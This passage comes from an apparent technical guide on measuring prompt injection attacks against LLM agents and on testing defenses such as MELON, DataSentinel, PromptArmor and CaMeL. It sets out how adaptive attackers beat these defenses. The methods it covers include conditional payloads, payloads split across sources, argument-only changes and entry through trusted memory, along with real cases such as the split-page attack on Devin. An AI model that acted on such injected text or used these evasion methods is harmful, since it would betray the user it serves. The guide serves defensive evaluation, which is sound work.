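| | Outsider who sends an email | User | Insider at the developer |
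|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Public documentation; the victim's request only by guessing | Their own request, and any of the system prompt that the model reveals | System prompt, defense and settings |
| Feedback | Usually only the effect, such as a forwarded email arriving | Every reply, and any tool calls on display | Logs, tool calls and detector scores |
| Live attempts | One per email, until somebody notices | As many as the account allows | As many as go unnoticed |
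| Rehearsals | Many, if a copy is on sale or free to download | Many | Many, on internal copies |

The outsider's position depends mostly on the last row. If anyone can subscribe to the assistant, an outsider can test attacks on their own copy and get the same feedback as any user. They still don't know the victim's request or the other emails, but they can guess a likely request, since many people ask for a summary of the morning's mail. Outsiders can't test this way on an assistant that a bank built for its own staff.

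A defender can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Lakera, a security company, recommends using session history to identify suspicious users early and block them. This is better suited to stopping attackers who use their own accounts, including those rehearsing an attack, than to stopping live attempts by email, where the session belongs to the victim and the sender can change addresses.

A defender can also keep something secret. A fresh random delimiter stays secret even from an attacker who has read all the code, but a fixed hidden prompt contained in that code does not.

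### Twelve defenses attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defenses with programs and people that could learn from failed attempts. These adaptive attacks, mentioned earlier, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the reported success rates for most had been near zero. The USENIX Security conference published the paper in 2026.

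All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose a payload, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search. The first was GCG, the gradient search from jailbreak research. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, rewarding it for payloads that scored well. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote promising earlier payloads. The fourth was a contest for human attackers with $20,000 in prizes.

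The regions that the attackers wrote come from the established test for each defense:

| Defenses | Test set | Region the attacker writes | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers, RPO | HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | User's turn | Reinforcement learning; also gradients for RPO |
| StruQ | Pairs of instructions and data | Data field | Reinforcement learning |
| DataSentinel | Liu, Jia and colleagues' benchmark | Start of the data field | Reinforcement learning |
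| Spotlighting, sandwiching, Meta SecAlign, MELON and four detectors | AgentDojo | Slot in a tool result | Evolutionary search and people |

Nasr and colleagues say they followed the original protocol for DataSentinel. They reused StruQ's data source, and they tested Meta SecAlign in the agent setting where its paper had reported a 2% attack success rate. Their evolutionary search reached 96% in that setting. For the other defenses, their description shows which region the attacker controls, but not whether the operation, budget and positions match those in the original papers. The attacker's goal changed in at least one case. The program that attacked StruQ could choose the word the model had to output, and it raised its score by repeating a string many times. Nasr and colleagues report this as a flaw in the scoring.

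One evaluation on AgentDojo compared a single fixed attack with an evolutionary search that could make up to 800 tries per scenario. The last column leaves out scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Model | Defense | Fixed attack | Search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard (a detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
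| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A team that added a defense to this model and tested it only with that attack would have measured a 0% success rate and learned nothing about the defense. The headline figure also needs qualifying for GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defense.

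Only the MELON experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the attacker's knowledge. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden prompt in place of the user's request. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search without information about the defense succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the search found payloads that act differently in the second run, and succeeded 95% of the time. Not knowing the defense therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, far too little for MELON to rely on secrecy.

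Some of the feedback was better than an outsider could get from a live system. The search received the detectors' confidence scores as well as their verdicts. Against DataSentinel, whose test question asks a model to repeat a secret key, the attack's score included how readily that model would produce the key. The resulting rates therefore measure whether a defense withstands a strong attacker, not how often a stranger's first email would work. An outsider can narrow this gap by rehearsing, since three of the four detectors are open models that anyone can run to read the scores.

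The human contestants knew less, since nobody told them whether a defense was present, and their feedback differed, since they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best single contestant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most individual submissions failed. Only 0.4% succeeded against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode. That rate would make the defense look strong if we ignored how many people could keep trying.

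The share of successful submissions is also a poor way to rank defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 28.8% without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The contest rewarded shorter payloads, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting variations. This probably explains the higher share, rather than spotlighting having helped the attackers.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already bypassed eight defenses with success rates above 50%. Neither result applies to every kind of defense. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, which plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not have succeeded against such systems.

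### Static tests and adaptive attackers

A static test fixes its attacks in advance. Shire and Kim (2026) state that *PIDS-Bench* evaluates prompt injection detectors this way. Its attacker draws from six types of injection, gets no feedback and never adapts. An attack counts as successful if the detector lets it through, regardless of what the model behind the detector then does.

Fixed attacks are a reasonable choice for Shire and Kim's main question, how many harmless inputs the detectors block, because measuring that requires no attacker. One detector with a combined precision and recall score above 0.98 still blocked about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts they took from public sources. The fixed attacks also exposed a weakness that an adaptive attacker would soon find through feedback. One detector caught nearly all attacks in most settings but only 43.5% of those in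 the code domain.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, define two attackers who can both plant any text in tool results, at any step. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, also define two, but divide them differently:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Feedback | Revises payloads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim | Six types of injection | None | No |
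| He, Zhu and colleagues, "realistic" | Nothing about the agent, defense or user's task | None | No |
| He, Zhu and colleagues, "adaptive" | Agent, defense and user's task | Inputs, outputs and the defense's responses | Yes |
| He, Wang and colleagues, static | Everything about the defense except secret credentials | None | No |
| He, Wang and colleagues, adaptive | The same | The agent's behavior from start to finish | Yes |

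AttriGuard reruns each step with a version of the tool results that has less power to direct the agent, and blocks tool calls that don't recur. Fixed attacks never succeeded against it. The adaptive attacker succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against competing defenses that had done well against fixed attacks. This is good evidence that AttriGuard resists adaptive attacks better than those defenses do. The results don't show which advantage helped the attacker, because its knowledge, feedback and number of attempts all changed together. The subscriber who rehearses on a private mailbox falls between the two classes, with a working copy of the defense but no view of the victim's session.

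He, Wang and colleagues define static and adaptive attackers as having the same knowledge, so comparing them should isolate the effect of feedback and retries. Across the defenses they tested on a small Qwen model, the highest attack success rate averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the static attacks were ready-made templates that didn't use the attacker's knowledge. The static figure also comes from 420 cases, while the adaptive figure comes from 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so part of the 20-point increase may come from the choice of cases.

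The paper's defense, RETA, trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's task. It kept the success rate of each of the six adaptive attacks below 10%, or fewer than four successes in 40 cases. The average was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other.

### From one try to a hundred

If each try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

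P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and an 87% chance in 100. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that 98% of attacks fail, even though an attacker who can retry 100 times would probably get through.

Real tries are often not independent, because cases differ in difficulty. A model may resist one scenario however often the attacker tries, and fail easily in another. All four rows below have an average success rate of 2% on the first try:

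| How the 2% arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 2% chance | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half the cases have a 4% chance, the rest none | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| One case in ten has a 20% chance, the rest none | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| One case in fifty always fails, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A reader can't tell from the first-try rate alone which row applies. Figures that Superalign reproduces from Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show that actual results can be far from the first row. Attacks on an agent that operates a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Some scenarios evidently resisted nearly every attempt, but that doesn't make the others safer.

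Feedback can raise an attack's success rate, because an attacker who sees why one payload failed can write a better one. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, lets an attacker model read the defender's earlier replies and change its approach over 15 rounds. The defender treats each round as a new conversation. With the same 21 scenarios, models and scoring, the success rate is 0% to 1% if only the attacker's first turn counts and 8.3% to 19.0% over all 15 rounds.

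Repetition alone could explain the increase, without any learning from feedback. Fifteen independent tries at 1% each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, which is within the measured range. To separate learning from repetition, an experimenter would have to compare these attackers with others that make 15 attempts without seeing any replies. Either way, a defender's test that stops after the first turn misses nearly all the successful attacks.

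Jain and colleagues also found that a model's overall attack success rate can obscure a weakness in one scenario. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so "15 attempts" is less informative if the threat model doesn't specify which attacker makes them.

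### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe a model's safety tests, when they release a model. Their prompt injection results use different units:

| Model | Surface attacked | Attempts | Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, internal test | Third-party content that an agent reads | Average per query | OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% |
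| GPT-6 Astra, external test | Coding, tool use, computer use | 15 per scenario | Attacks from earlier contests | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Adaptive | 0.41% |
| Grok 4.20 | AgentDojo | Not given | Not given | 33% |

Both GPT-6 rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. The card reports the internal result as a defender success rate of 99.79%. OpenAI also used automated attacks of this kind to train the model, so the figure may partly reflect that training. For the external test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from contests held earlier in the year. The 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviors tested. The attempts come from a fixed collection that predates Astra's release, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker who adapts to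 Astra would succeed.

Readers would form very different impressions of the same model depending on whether they saw only the 0.21% result or only the 8.5% result. Fifteen independent tries at 0.21% would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, so the number of attempts explains some of the gap, and the choice of attacks presumably explains much of the rest. Neither result comes with a full account of what the attacker knew. OpenAI states the rule for counting attempts more clearly in its multi-turn jailbreak tests. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

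Anthropic organized the prompt injection part of a system card by attacker and surface, with sections on external red teaming (attacks by hired testers), adaptive attackers, a live bug bounty and coding. In its June card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. For Claude Fable 5, a summary by Digital Applied (2026) gives a coding attack success rate of 0.41% but doesn't specify the denominator. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, at least one of 200 independent attempts on a scenario would succeed 56% of the time.

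xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists a single AgentDojo rate of 0.33 in its results table. The name of the benchmark tells a reader roughly which region the attacker writes. But AgentDojo accepts any attack, from one fixed template to an 800-step search, and on GPT-5 Mini that choice alone moved the result from 0% to 75%.

*Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on indirect prompt injection, but the post covers Gemini 2.5 and is too old to compare with the 2026 cards. The other companies have also published newer cards, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The figures in the table are therefore better evidence of how companies report attacks than of how well their latest models resist them.

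## How to test a defense for unstated assumptions about control

A defense can stop every attack in a benchmark because the attacks share a property that it depends on, such as a payload that always comes last. An attacker can often change that property without gaining access to anything new. The hostile sender in the email example writes the whole message, so they can move the payload to the first line, spread it over two messages, or word it so that it affects only certain requests. A tester can make the same changes one at a time to see whether the defense still works.

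Each change needs two measurements, the attack success rate with the defense (s_d) and without it (s₀). The share of successes that remains is

r = s_d / s₀

Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time without a defense and 6% with it, so r is 10%. After the tester moves the payload, the rates are 10% and 6%. The defended rate hasn't changed, but r has risen to 60%, so the defense now stops 40% of the attacks that would have worked. If the undefended rate s₀ is zero, r is undefined and the tester learns nothing about the defense.

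| Step | What the tester changes | What stays the same | Defenses it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position of the payload in its region | Wording, goal, region | Models trained against injections in one position |
| 2 | Contents of the trusted and untrusted regions, which trade places | Wording | Models trained to rank roles |
| 3 | Number of sources, from one to two | Goal, total length | Classifiers and filters that check items one by one |
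| 4 | Whether the effect depends on the user's request | Goal, region | Detectors that run a trial with a different request |
| 5 | The effect, from a new action to a new argument in an expected action | Region, length | Checks on plans, tool names or the presence of instructions |
| 6 | Entry through a region that the defense trusts | Wording, goal | Defenses that rely on labels of trust |

The steps are ordered roughly from least to most work. Moving a payload takes a line of code, while testing entry through a trusted region may require an environment with memory or installable tools.

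### What text the defense receives

Before making any of these changes, a tester should log the exact text that reaches the defense, because test code can supply text that no real defender would have. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured this effect on guardrails, which are separate models that block harmful requests before the main model sees them.

A protected system can refuse a request because the guardrail blocks it or because the main model declines it. When the guardrail blocks a request, the system returns a fixed sentence and the main model never receives the request, so the researchers could count the two kinds of refusal separately. They used WildGuard as the guardrail for two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each setting.

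| Text the guardrail receives | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Giving the guardrail the original request lowered the attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%, but a real attacker would send only the disguised request. In the image setting, WildGuard can't read the request. It blocked no images, harmful or harmless, so its false alarm rate would have looked perfect.

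Zhang and colleagues traced the 99% to how test code stores an attack. A widely used benchmark keeps the original request and the attacker's text in neighboring fields of the same record, and nothing marks which one a defense should read. In the other published test code they examined, one program stored the original request but never used it, and the defense in another couldn't read the wrong field because it reads only the model's output.

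They identified only one distorted result, in their own measurements of ECSO, a defense that rechecks answers using image captions. ECSO's largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 once it received the attacker's text. They therefore describe a structural hazard with one known instance, not an error throughout the field. They expect the direction of the effect to carry over to other systems, but not its size, since they tested only three families of defense on two open models. Their attacks were jailbreaks, but a test of a prompt injection detector could go wrong in the same way, for example by giving the detector the payload alone instead of the whole document.

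### How common detectors work

The simplest detectors are classifiers that label one item at a time, such as a tool result. *PISmith* (2026) describes two of them, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard, which is also designed to avoid flagging harmless text. Such a classifier relies on a single item containing enough of the attack to recognize. It also needs a low false alarm rate to be usable. In one comparison, PromptGuard caught every attack in a set of optimized attacks but flagged between 60% and 100% of clean samples, depending on the task.

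*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts a general-purpose language model to decide whether a piece of data contains an injected instruction and, if so, to copy out the injected part. A program finds that passage in the data, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it. The agent then continues with the rest. The method assumes the payload is a separate passage that either reads like an instruction or clearly departs from the user's task.

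On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and detector, PromptArmor cut the attack success rate from 54.53% to 0.00% and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results. An automated search for better attack templates raised the success rate with the defense in place to only 0.34%. PromptArmor was far less effective against the payloads in MetaPI, which use different tasks and goals.

Known-answer detection uses a model's susceptibility to injected instructions to detect them. The detector prompts a model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows, then attaches the data. If the string is missing from the output, the model has presumably followed an instruction in the data. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) strengthens this method by training the detection model to be easier to hijack. The training alternates between optimizing payloads that evade the detector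 but still hijack the application, and updating the detector to catch them.

Liu, Jia and colleagues state clearly that they assume an attacker who can rewrite the whole data field and knows everything except the secret string. In their tests, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of existing attacks, with almost no false alarms. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, however, it missed 48.78% of contaminated tool results. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that known-answer detection has a structural weakness.

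All of these detectors look for a payload in text. MELON, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), looks at the agent's behavior. It relies on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action hardly depends on what the user asked for:

P(next action | user's task, earlier actions, observations) ≈ P(next action | observations)

At each step, MELON runs the agent a second time. This masked run receives all the observations so far, joined into one text, with a neutral request in place of the user's task. The request asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds. MELON saves every tool call from the masked runs because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's. If a call in the original run closely resembles a saved one, MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

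With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%, but it also lowered utility without an attack from 80.41% to 68.04%. The defense assumes that the payload causes the same tool call whatever the user asked for.

### Steps 1 and 2: position and role

To test position, the tester puts the same payload at the start, middle and end of its region. If the region holds several items, such as five emails, the tester also tries the payload in the first and last items. The tester should also move the trusted instruction in a run without an attack. This checks for a shortcut that Chen and colleagues found in a model trained only on payloads at the end. That model answered some legitimate requests with an empty reply.

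Step 2 tests whether a model uses the source of an instruction or only its wording. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) distinguishes a model that perceives roles, and should therefore cope with new attacks, from one that has memorized what attacks look like. Exchanging the contents of the regions gives four cases:

| Instruction | In the trusted region | In the untrusted region |
|---|---|---|
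| Ordinary wording | Follow | Treat as data |
| Wording typical of attacks | Follow, unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it | Treat as data |

A model that perceives roles treats the two columns differently, while a model that has memorized attacks treats the two rows differently. Both kinds of model pass standard benchmarks, which mostly cover the top left cell (utility) and the bottom right cell (security). The other two cells expose shortcuts that role training can teach, such as refusing whenever a suspicious sentence appears anywhere.

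The tester can also keep the text fixed and change only which message holds it. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) uses this design for a model that grades answers, where an answer may contain text meant to influence its grade. Two conditions have the same grading instructions in the system message, but one places the answer in the user message and the other in a simulated tool result. Other conditions add warnings about the answer, to separate the effect of the message's role from the effect of the warning.

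### Step 3: two sources

The split test divides the attacker's text between two emails, two web pages or two tool results, so that the attack succeeds only if the agent combines them. The total payload length should stay the same, for instance 150 tokens in each of two emails instead of 300 in one. The tester should also run each half alone and both halves joined in one source. If the defense stops the joined version but not the split one, it depends on the whole attack arriving in one source.

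In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe a real case in which an attack on the coding agent Devin was split across two web pages. The first page led the agent to start a local server that exposed its files and to visit the second page, which led it to open the server to the internet.

A classifier that checks each page separately can therefore miss such an attack, and so can PromptArmor or known-answer detection when applied to one item at a time. MELON should have less trouble, because its masked run processes all the observations together. A defense that passes this step may still fail the next one.

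### Step 4: effects that depend on the request

Some payloads take effect only if the user makes a particular request, such as asking to pay an invoice. The tester needs one request that meets the condition and one that doesn't. If the test included only requests that don't meet it, the attack success rate would be 0% because the payload never became active. The threat model also has to assume that the attacker has some idea of what users ask for, though it isn't hard to guess that someone will want to pay an invoice.

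This step exposes MELON and known-answer detection, which both try out the data with a request that isn't the user's. MELON's masked run asks for a summary, so a payload that waits for a payment request causes no tool call and leaves nothing to match. Zhu and colleagues' mathematical guarantee has the same gap. It covers a version of MELON that uses n neutral requests and raises an alarm if the average similarity between the original action and the masked ones exceeds a threshold θ. If μ is the expected similarity during an attack and the masked runs are independent, the probability of missing the attack is at most

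exp(−2n(μ − θ)²), provided that μ > θ

For n = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this gives e⁻⁸, or about 0.03% (the paper prints 0.018%). The condition μ > θ is an assumption about the attacker. If none of the 100 neutral requests activates the payload, the masked actions won't resemble the original one, and μ will be low. If μ is 0.3, the probability of catching the attack is at most 0.03%, by the same inequality. Adding masked runs then makes MELON more likely to miss the attack.

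Liu and colleagues found a related problem with known-answer detection. They used one StruQ-trained model as both the detector and the application's model, and optimized payloads to get past the detector. The detector missed 99% of them because its model ignored them. But 5% of the missed attacks still succeeded in the application, because there the same model read the payload after a different instruction.

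### Step 5: only an argument changes

In this step, the attack tries to make the agent perform the action the user asked for, but with a wrong recipient, amount or answer. If the user asks the email assistant to send Anna the contract, the attack changes only Anna's address. The tester should compare this attack with one that adds a new action, using a payload of similar length in the same place.

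Systems that fix the agent's plan in advance, as CaMeL does, can stop an attacker from adding a new action, but they still need a policy on arguments to stop the attacker from substituting the wrong address. MELON compares emails only by recipient, so it can't detect a change that affects only the text. Zhu and colleagues found that 48 of 66 attacks that got past MELON worked through the agent's written reply rather than a tool call, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

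The researchers tried comparing the replies as well, but the attack success rate rose from 0.95% to 17.33% because the text of the two runs differed even when their harmful tool calls matched.

DataSentinel has a similar limit. It missed at most 6% of adaptive attacks when the injected task differed from the user's, but 87% when both tasks were to judge whether a text is positive or negative. DataSentinel detects instructions, and when the tasks match, the attacker needs only data that leads to the wrong answer.

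A written reply can also do harm without any tool call. Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which a spreadsheet cell caused the model to add special characters to its answer when the user asked about a particular customer. The Mac's Terminal program interpreted those characters and sent other customers' data over the network. The model produced only text, so a log of its tool calls would have shown nothing unusual.

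### Step 6: entry through a trusted region

In the last step, the tester lists every region that the defense trusts and places the same payload in each in turn. These regions may include tool descriptions, skills, stored memory and email from colleagues. Many defenses will fail, and some papers say openly that they should. *SecPO* (2026) defines prompt injection under the assumption that the agent knows which parts of its input to trust. A failure in this step is therefore not necessarily a flaw in the defense, but it identifies a region where the defense depends on every writer being honest.

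The tester should also get the payload into the trusted region as an attacker would. Sending a hostile email that induces the assistant to save the payload in its notes tests both the control on writing to memory and the label the note receives. Pasting the payload directly into the notes tests only what happens afterwards. If the attack works when the payload is pasted but fails when it is emailed, the protection comes from the control on writing, and another route into memory could still get around it.

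### Nine properties and the gaps between benchmarks

Chang and colleagues give the most systematic account of how injections differ. They classify each attack by nine binary properties, considering the payload together with the user's task and the system that processes it. They include a property only if changing it can affect whether a defense works.

| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted or trusted |
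| Fragmentation | One payload or several |
| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden |
| Readability | Readable as written, or in need of decoding or translation |
| Condition | None, or a stated condition |
| Agent's saved state | Left alone, or changed for later tasks |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task, or related |
| Effect | Changes which actions occur, or only their arguments and output |
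| User's task | Disrupted or preserved |

Four of the six steps above each vary one of these nine properties. Steps 1 and 2 test position and the exchange of roles, which are not among the nine, so a benchmark that covered all nine would still need those two steps.

The researchers classified the attacks in nine benchmarks. Most concentrate on a single visible, readable payload that has no condition and does not alter memory. The number of attacks is a poor measure of their variety. LLMail-Inject, for example, has 208,095 unique attacks, but they come from four scenarios.

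A set of benchmarks can include conditional attacks and attacks from trusted sources without including any attack that is both. Nine properties form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of values, for 144 combinations in total. The benchmarks together miss 19 of these (13%). Among the 36 combinations in which both properties take their less common value, they miss 15 (42%). These counts are minimums, because covering every pair doesn't guarantee covering every group of three. Some benchmarks don't specify which sources the system trusts, so they can't fill the gaps that involve the source.

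### What happened when three properties changed at once

Chang and colleagues tested whether such gaps matter using the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment. They paired each task with one randomly chosen attack, and a language model rewrote every case so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's topic and limited to changing content. The pipeline accepted 35 rewritten cases on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

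They tested the cases on GPT-5.6 Luna alone and with four defenses. One of these was a classifier built on DeBERTa, a small language model. On the original cases, no attack succeeded in any configuration. The variants gave different results, and the researchers also ran them on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Defense | Luna, successes in 40 variants | Llama, successes in 40 variants | Llama, utility under attack |
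|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 (17.5%) | 10 (25%) | 35% |
| CaMeL | 1 (2.5%) | 1 (2.5%) | 25% |
| MELON | 8 (20%) | 8 (20%) | 35% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 3 (7.5%) | 5 (12.5%) | 22.5% |
| PromptArmor | 3 (7.5%) | 2 (5%) | 35% |

The zeros on the original cases are no evidence that any of the defenses work on Luna, since the undefended model also resisted every attack. The seven successful attacks on the variants are more informative. All seven cases went from failure to success and none went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split this one-sided would happen only 1.6% of the time.

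With 40 cases, each case is worth 2.5 percentage points, so many of the differences between defenses mean little. MELON's 20% and the undefended model's 17.5% differ by one case, and CaMeL differs from PromptArmor and the DeBERTa classifier by two. PromptArmor and the classifier each allowed four fewer successful attacks than no defense. Even if every attack that succeeded against them also succeeded against the undefended model, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided 12.5% of the time. CaMeL allowed six fewer than no defense, which is borderline evidence of a real difference.

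The differences in utility are much larger. On Luna, the agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa classifier and 27.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 20 more tasks with PromptArmor than with the classifier, although the attack success rate was the same for both. CaMeL's low utility may also have improved its security score, because an attack that alters the result of a task is unlikely to succeed if the agent never produces that result.

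Meta SecAlign 70B, a separate model trained to resist injections, had an attack success rate of 17.5%. Undefended Luna had the same rate, but the undefended Llama of the same size is a closer comparison, and the two differed by three cases. The results on GPT-4o mini are clearer. Attacks on the undefended model succeeded in none of the original cases but in 45% of the variants. PromptArmor reduced the rate on the variants to 12.5% with 75% utility, and CaMeL reduced it to 5% with 32.5% utility. PromptArmor's improvement of 13 cases over the undefended model is hard to attribute to chance.

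The experiment shows that a clean result on the original cases did not carry over to the variants, but it does not show which change was responsible. The rewriting altered three properties together, and sometimes also the user's task, the attacker's goal or the definition of success, so the researchers call the shifts descriptive, not causal. Given its mechanism, MELON would be expected to do poorly against both conditional attacks and attacks that change only content. A test that made one change at a time would separate the two explanations for its poor result.

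### Protection that comes from ignoring the context

A defense can also pass all six steps by keeping the agent from using outside text. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 defenses and judged that 34 could not handle context-dependent tasks, in which the user lets something the agent reads determine its next action. For example, a user might ask the agent to install a program by following its documentation. The five benchmarks they reviewed had no such tasks, so a defense could block or ignore outside text without lowering its utility scores.

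The figure of 34 comes from reading the papers, not from testing each defense. Wang, Li and colleagues did test eight defenses, on GPT-4o mini, with a benchmark of context-dependent tasks called AgentPI. MELON and Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, stopped almost all attacks that switched the agent to a different tool. Neither helped much when the attack changed a parameter, supplied a false fact for an if-then decision or corrupted a calculation. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack. It took about 21% less time than the undefended agent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals.

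Each step in the procedure therefore needs a matching legitimate case. If the tester hides a payload in one invoice, another invoice should contain an account number that the agent needs to use. If the payload is an instruction in a file, the user should sometimes ask the agent to follow the instructions in that file.

Researchers disagree about the right behavior in the last case. MELON raised nine false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, all on requests to carry out instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms are correct because nobody had checked the instructions. AgentPI treats such delegation as a normal task that attackers may abuse. A tester has to decide which threat model applies before counting errors, since the same alarm is a success under the first and a loss of utility under the second.

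The scoring also needs more than two outcomes, because a test that checks only for obedience would count it in the defense's favor when a model ignores text it should have processed. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) separates cases in which a model obeys an instruction in the data, processes it as data, or ignores it. If a user asks for a translation of an email that contains a command, the correct output includes the translated command. In the paper's tests, models processed a plain embedded question as data 81.6% of the time and ignored it 10.7% of the time. When the question came with an instruction to disregard the context, they processed it as data 47.4% of the time and ignored it 27.8% of the time.

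## How to write the threat model and compare two results

Most papers describe their attacker in a paragraph that gives a goal and a channel, and usually whether the attacker knows the defense. That paragraph tends to omit the assumptions that a good test exposes, such as a payload that always comes last or a trusted note that a stranger dictated. Readers rarely notice these omissions in prose, but a form with a field for each assumption would make them easier to see.

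### A one-page form

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| 1. Regions and writers | Every region of the context, and everyone who can put or change text there |
| 2. Control | Operation, budget and positions for each region the attacker can write |
| 3. Persistence | When the attacker writes the text, when the model reads it, and how the system labels it each time |
| 4. Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the parts they can't write, including the user's request and the defense |
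| 5. Feedback | What the attacker sees after each try, including refusals and timing |
| 6. Attempts | Live attempts, rehearsals, and the rule for counting success over several tries |
| 7. Goal | The outcome that counts, how the test detects it, and whether it exceeds the writer's legitimate authority |
| 8. Trust | Regions, programs and people that the defense assumes to be honest |
| 9. Out of scope | Attacks and harms that the results don't cover |

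Authors should write "any" where they mean it. If a certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, they can write "any" in the knowledge field, which is a strong claim. Leaving the field blank claims nothing, though readers often take a blank to mean "any".

Most fields need two values, one for what the threat model allows and one for what the experiment used. For StruQ, either value alone would mislead a reader, because the threat model let the attacker modify the data in any way, while the main tests put the payload at the end.

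Fields 2 and 8 should have no region in common. If they do, the defense trusts text that the attacker can write. Field 7 includes the owner-authority rule from agent work. The form describes only the attacker, so a paper on prompt injection should also list the kinds of attack tested. The nine properties in *The Devil is in the Context* can serve as a checklist.

### The email assistant

Here is the form for the hostile sender, who wants the user's mail to reach an outside address. The middle column describes what this sender can really do, and the right-hand column describes the test of the send lock, assuming the team wrote its 200 payloads in advance and never revised them.

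| Field | Granted | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Regions and writers | One of five emails; the assistant's notes, through the assistant | One of five emails |
| Control | Email: write all, 300 tokens, any of five slots. Notes: append, 20 tokens, before the request | Email: write all, 300 tokens, newest slot |
| Persistence | Email read on Monday; notes written on Monday and read on Friday as the assistant's own | Session ends on Monday |
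| Knowledge | The send lock; a likely request, but not its wording | None used |
| Feedback | Live: only mail that arrives. On a private copy: every reply and tool call | None |
| Attempts | One live email a day; any number of rehearsals | 200 cases, one try each |
| Goal | Mail reaches an address the user didn't choose, which no sender may decide | An instruction to forward mail succeeds |
| Trust | Developer, tool definitions, user's turn, notes | The same |
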